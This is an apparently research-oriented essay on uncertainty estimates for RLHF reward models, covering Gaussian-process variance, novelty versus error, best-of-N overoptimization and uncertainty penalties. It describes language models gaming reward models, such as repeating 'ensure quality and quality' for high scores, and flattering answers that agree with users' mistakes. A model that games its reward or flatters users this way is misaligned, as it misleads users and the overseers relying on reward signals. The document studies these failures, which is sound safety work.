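In low-dimensional preference learning, unlike with embeddings, a Gaussian kernel can distinguish near inputs from far ones without any tuning for dimension. Suppose a person compares cars described by price and fuel use, and a Gaussian process models how much the person likes each car. If 100 cars are spread over a unit square, the nearest one to a new car is typically about 0.05 away, while two random cars are about 0.52 apart. With a length scale of ℓ = 0.2, the kernel gives a correlation of 0.97 at the first distance and 0.03 at the second.

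Ten comparisons of nearly identical cars against an option of known value can together lower a prior variance of 1 to about 0.29, and a hundred can lower it to 0.04. Cars far from all of these keep a variance close to 1. An analyst can plot the variance to see whether the length scale is reasonable.

The same approach would work on language-model responses if two numbers, such as length and reading level, described them well enough. Choosing a few features by hand removes distance concentration, but it is a deliberate feature collapse, because the Gaussian process can't flag any difference that the features leave out. For example, a fluent response with an invented citation could have the same length and reading level as hundreds of honest ones in the training data, so its variance would be low. Learned embeddings keep many more of these differences, which is the main reason to work in thousands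 of dimensions despite distance concentration.

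## Whether unfamiliarity predicts reward errors

Even a variance that detects unfamiliar inputs perfectly could still predict reward errors poorly, because reward models often score unfamiliar responses correctly and can misjudge responses of a kind common in their training data.

### Four combinations of novelty and error

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes novelty from error for image classifiers in safety-critical systems. Applied to reward models, this distinction gives four cases, because a model can score both familiar and unfamiliar inputs either correctly or incorrectly.

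| | Reward about right | Reward badly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar response | A clear, correct answer to a common question | A long, flattering answer that agrees with the user's mistake |
| Unfamiliar response | A correct proof in unusual notation | Repeated phrases that happen to score highly |

A novelty warning handles the correct answer and the repeated phrases well. It needlessly rejects the unusual proof, and it misses the flattering answer.

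The repeated phrases come from a real case in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024), where a language model trained too long against a small reward model ended up writing "ensure quality and quality" over and over. The small model gave this a reward of 7.1, while a much larger reward model, used as a stand-in for the true reward, gave it −0.9.

The flattering answer is harder to catch because the error may be in the labels. Raters often prefer detailed answers, and a reward model can learn from this that length itself is good. More comparisons of the same kind then reinforce the mistake while lowering the variance, because the variance depends on where the inputs lie and hardly at all on which answers the raters chose.

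Needless rejection matters more for reward models than for classifiers. A classifier of cats and dogs can't label a frog correctly, so rejecting the frog loses no correct answer. But a reward model can rank any two responses correctly, however unfamiliar they are, so rejecting them may discard a correct ranking.

How well novelty predicts error depends on how far accuracy falls on unfamiliar inputs. The chat-trained reward models of Razin and colleagues ranked 75.2% of familiar pairs correctly and 66.5% of paraphrased or translated ones. Suppose half of all pairs are unfamiliar and a perfect novelty detector flags exactly those. It would miss 43% of the ranking errors, and two thirds of the pairs it flagged would be ranked correctly. Its AUROC for detecting errors would be only 0.55. For the models trained on mathematics, whose accuracy fell from 97.1% to 50.5% on chat and code, the same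 calculation gives an AUROC of 0.80. The modest correlations that Xu and colleagues found between uncertainty and accuracy are therefore unsurprising.

### The objection to novelty detection

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that no score taken from a classifier trained only on familiar data measures novelty. Feature-based scores measure how far an input's embedding is from the training embeddings, and uncertainty scores measure how unsure the classifier is about which label to assign. An input from a different distribution can have an embedding close to the training embeddings and still receive a confident label.

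In one test, a classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. The dogs' embeddings almost entirely overlapped those of the cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. This overlap, called feature collapse, affects a Gaussian process on the same embeddings just as much.

They also measured how much irrelevant directions worsen detection. Using four classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs, they computed Mahalanobis distance from only the 32 to 256 principal components that worked best for each set of unfamiliar images. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But picking the components required examples from that set, and components that suited one set made detection worse on others. A developer who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar response to expect can't choose the components this way.

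Their argument against epistemic uncertainty starts with a model trained on unlimited familiar data. The model would have no uncertainty left about its parameters, but it could still receive unfamiliar inputs. When they fitted a Bayesian last layer to a classifier's embeddings, detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse as the training set grew, approaching that of a classifier with no parameter uncertainty.

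This argument applies less to a Gaussian process's variance. With a linear kernel and plenty of data, adding more data shrinks the variance by about the same factor in every direction the training inputs cover and leaves it unchanged in the others, so inputs ranked by variance stay in the same order. Li and colleagues instead plot the highest class probability, which depends less on the variance as the variance shrinks. More data can therefore make the variance too small to serve as a penalty without making it worse for ranking inputs.

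In one of their language examples, a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another was 96.3% accurate on Multi-NLI, its training dataset. A threshold on its uncertainty scores that accepted 95% of familiar examples also accepted more than 95% of those from SNLI, a different dataset. The scores clearly failed to detect that the SNLI examples were new. But SNLI poses the same kind of problem, so the model's low uncertainty was justified if it solved most of them correctly.

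### Variance as an estimate of error

The best reply to Li and colleagues accepts that the variance doesn't measure novelty and denies that it should. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that common uncertainty scores estimate regret, which is a predictor's excess error over the best possible predictor. For a Gaussian process this is a one-line result. If the reward f(x) has predicted mean m(x) and variance v(x), then

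E[(f(x) − m(x))²] = v(x)

The variance is thus the expected squared error, which is closer to what an overseer wants than novelty is. But this holds only if the kernel describes how the reward really varies and the raters' errors are independent. If most raters share a preference for length, their errors are not independent, and the flattering answer again gets a low variance.

Paplhám and colleagues built a one-dimensional example in which sparse data and large errors occur in different places. In one region the true function oscillates too rapidly for the fitted curve to follow, and in another the training data are sparse. An ideal error detector flags the oscillating region. An ideal novelty detector flags the sparse region, and a Gaussian process with one length scale would tend to do the same, since its variance doesn't depend on how badly the curve fits.

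They then checked whether methods that are good at detecting novelty are also good at finding regret. Their main dataset, CIFAR-10H, has about fifty human labels for each of 10,000 images, so they could measure how far each prediction is from the real distribution of opinion. They ranked fourteen methods, including SNGP and a Bayesian last layer, on both tasks and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 would mean the rankings were identical.

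| Rankings compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Regret, two training seeds | 0.93 |
| Regret and detection of similar unfamiliar images | 0.18 |
| Regret and detection of very different images | 0.04 |

Agreement was higher on photographs of faces labeled by apparent age (0.64 and 0.47). On CIFAR-10H, agreement with other measures of error ranged from 0.22 to 0.53. A high AUROC for novelty is therefore weak evidence that a method finds errors. But these correlations compare methods rather than inputs, and Paplhám and colleagues measured regret only on familiar test images. Novelty could still predict error well once responses have drifted far from the training data.

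Other recent work still uses novelty detection. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) cites the objection but finds that mutual information, a standard measure of epistemic uncertainty, separated familiar from unfamiliar images better than two alternatives. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) does not claim to resolve the issue, but notes that its score compares each test input directly with the training data. A Gaussian process makes a similar comparison through its kernel, so the objections about features apply to it more directly than the objection about label uncertainty.

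### What optimization changes

So far the responses have come from a fixed source. In practice, a developer uses the reward model to choose among responses, and this changes which errors matter. The simplest method is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward.

Suppose the true quality of responses is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the 99% of responses that are familiar and 3 on the 1% that are unfamiliar. The table compares approximate results for plain best-of-N and a version that first removes every unfamiliar response.

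| N | Chance that the winner is unfamiliar | True quality, no filter | True quality, filtered | Overrating left after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 1.35 | 1.37 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.95 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 72% | 1.25 | 2.90 | 0.72 |

Without the filter, true quality rises and then falls as the search widens, while the winning reward keeps rising. This is called reward overoptimization. Unfamiliar responses are rare but have the most extreme errors, so a wide enough search nearly always finds one that scores very highly. Novelty is therefore a far more useful signal here than on randomly chosen responses.

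In the last column, the winner is still overrated after filtering, and by more as N grows, because selection also favors errors in responses that look familiar. If those errors were as large as the errors in unfamiliar responses, filtering would not help.

Reinforcement learning may make this worse, because it changes what the language model writes. If a penalty discourages strange responses, training can move the model toward flattering ones with high rewards and low variance. Ensembles have a similar weakness, and Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which optimization exploited errors that all of an ensemble's members shared.

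### When a penalty can change the choice

An uncertainty penalty usually replaces the reward r with

r − k√v

where k sets its strength. If v is the same for every response, the penalty subtracts the same amount from every reward, and the highest reward stays the highest. Reinforcement learning with RLOO, which uses only differences between rewards, is unaffected as well. This holds whether the constant variance equals the prior, as in the first view, or is close to zero, as in the third.

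A nearly constant variance is almost as bad. The penalty can reverse the ranking of two responses only if it differs between them by more than their rewards do. If their variances are 0.9991 and 0.9997, their standard deviations differ by 0.0003, so k must be about 1,700 to overturn a reward gap of 0.5. A developer can choose such a k, or rescale the uncertainties to have a standard deviation of 1 across responses. Either method works if the small differences are informative, but it also amplifies rounding and approximation errors by the same factor.

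For best-of-N to benefit, the variance also has to differ between responses to the *same* prompt. If it were high for all mathematics and low for all chat, sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge would still help, as it seems to have done for Xu and colleagues, but penalizing uncertainty would lower the scores of all candidates for one problem by the same amount. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty in language models, discusses a similar gap, in which confidence scores that match average accuracy well often fail to separate right from wrong answers to a single question.

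### The penalties of 2024

Yang and colleagues estimated a reward model's uncertainty by applying Laplace's approximation to its LoRA weights. In their experiment, they treated a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and trained a 70-million-parameter reward model on its labels for pairs of responses. For each of 1,000 prompts, they sampled 12,500 responses and chose among them using the small model's reward, with and without a penalty for uncertainty.

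Without a penalty, the true reward began to fall once N was large. Subtracting a multiple of either the standard deviation or the variance gave considerably better results, with the variance perhaps slightly better. The penalty grew as selection became stronger, which fits the idea that a wider search reaches less familiar responses. However, the design favors the method because the same model defined the true reward and produced the labels. The small model therefore could not learn a bias from its raters, and the problem of raters favoring flattering answers hardly arises.

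Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, used only the last layer's embedding e. Their uncertainty is

U = b·√(eᵀM⁻¹e), with M = λI + Σ eᵢeᵢᵀ

where the sum runs over all preferred and rejected responses and b is a constant. This is close to the Bayesian linear head in *RewardUQ*, except that *RewardUQ* sums over differences between paired embeddings. The change matters. If both responses in every pair share some component, M treats its weight as well known, although no comparison contains any information about it.

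They prove that, for an infinitely wide network, the reward's error is with high probability at most U plus a constant. They drop the constant when comparing responses because it is the same in every response's bound. But the actual errors can still differ by any amount up to that constant, so a response with a tiny U may have a badly wrong reward.

Zhang and colleagues' more lasting contribution may be their argument against penalizing each response separately. Suppose the reward is w·z for a single feature z, and w could be anything from −1 to 1. One response has z = 1 and another has z = −1. Separate worst-case penalties lower both rewards by 1, but no single value of w lowers both. AdvPO, their training method, instead uses the plausible weight vector that is worst for the language model's responses on average, relative to a set of reference answers. They report that it beat both ordinary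 reinforcement learning and separate penalties in human-assisted evaluations on dialogue and summarization.

### Mahalanobis distance in a compressed space

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, changed the embedding before measuring distance. Their reward model, InfoRM, passes each response through a compressed representation S. Training maximizes

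I(S; Y) − β·I(X; S | Y)

where X is the text, Y is the rater's preference, I is mutual information and β sets the amount of compression. The representation should keep what predicts the preference and discard the rest.

They then measured each response's Mahalanobis distance from the language model's responses before reinforcement learning. GPT-4 labeled responses as hacked if they were overcautious, off-target, or verbose and repetitive. Across four language models and fifteen datasets, hacked responses were consistently much farther from the earlier responses than normal ones were. In an ordinary reward model's embedding space, outliers were more scattered and didn't reliably indicate hacking.

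This looks like evidence that fewer dimensions help. They might, if the smaller space keeps the direction of the shift, because a shift confined to one direction is easier to detect when fewer other directions vary.

But dimension can't be the whole explanation, because in the same compressed space, Euclidean distances for hacked and normal responses overlapped heavily, and cosine distances were all near zero. A Gaussian kernel with one length scale depends only on Euclidean distance, so it would probably have failed there too. Success seems to depend on which directions the compression keeps and how the distance weights them. Miao and colleagues also apply another mapping to make outliers stand out before testing for them statistically, and their comparison with an ordinary reward model relies on two-dimensional plots.

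Next they subtracted a multiple of the distance from the reward during training. GPT-4 compared the resulting language models with ones trained on InfoRM without the penalty. The table gives the shares of prompts on which the penalized model won and lost. The rest were ties.

| Language model | Helpfulness prompts, won / lost | Harmlessness prompts, won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 28.2% / 24.2% | 39.2% / 16.3% |
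| Llama3-8B | 25.8% / 20.8% | 43.6% / 17.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.5% / 19.4% | 42.0% / 20.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5% / 28.1% | 34.8% / 19.6% |

The penalty helped most on harmlessness prompts, where InfoRM alone still showed some hacking. On helpfulness prompts there was little hacking left to prevent, and the gains were mostly small.

These are the strongest results for a distance-based warning on a reward model, but GPT-4's criteria cover only responses that have become strange or repetitive. They don't include flattery or confident falsehoods, which may lie close to ordinary responses. Miao and colleagues do reduce one error that can occur in ordinary responses, the preference for length. Language models trained with InfoRM, their new reward model, wrote much shorter answers than those trained with an ordinary reward model. This improvement came before they added any distance penalty.

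### The cost of excess caution

Penalties also reject good answers. Suppose an ordinary answer has a reward of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and an unusual one has a reward of 3 with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the penalty is k standard deviations, the ordinary answer scores higher whenever k is above 1, even if the unusual one is better.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) criticize an earlier method that keeps the selected responses close to the language model's usual output. The method stops performance from falling as N grows, but it penalizes all unusual responses alike, including better ones. For most models, it struggled to beat plain best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

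Their alternative penalizes each response based on its own novelty. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's hidden activations on typical responses and use its error on a new response as the penalty. In the main experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote up to 512 answers to each problem. They trained the small network only on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

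| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward worked best, which reflects the reward model as much as the penalty. In one example, a long, wrong answer had the highest reward of 1,000 candidates and fell to 996th after the penalty, so length alone doesn't make an answer look familiar. But this answer also ignored an instruction about how to format the final number, and a simple format check might have caught it. Yu and colleagues don't compare their penalty with such a check.

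They also found that networks that copied the reward model's activations more accurately were worse detectors. Larger networks halved the copying error, but their accuracy at the largest N was 78.4% to 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for simpler networks. The larger networks could also reproduce unfamiliar activations, so their error was low on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. This resembles the third view's failure, though the method has no kernel or length scale.

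On GSM8K, excess caution reduced accuracy only slightly. In a separate test of how much weight to give the penalty, accuracy at N = 512 was 71.2% without the penalty, 81.0% at the best weight and 79.8% when answers were selected by the penalty alone. Grade-school problems are a lenient test, however, because a conventional answer is usually as good as an original one. The loss should be larger for research or creative writing, where the best answer may be unlike anything in the training data.

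Teaching a model to be uncertain about unusual inputs can reduce its accuracy. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier to give uncertain predictions on a set of outliers. The classifier became better at detecting most kinds of new object, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%. Sending uncertain responses to a stronger judge avoids some of these losses, since the judge can approve an unusual answer that a penalty for uncertainty would rule out.
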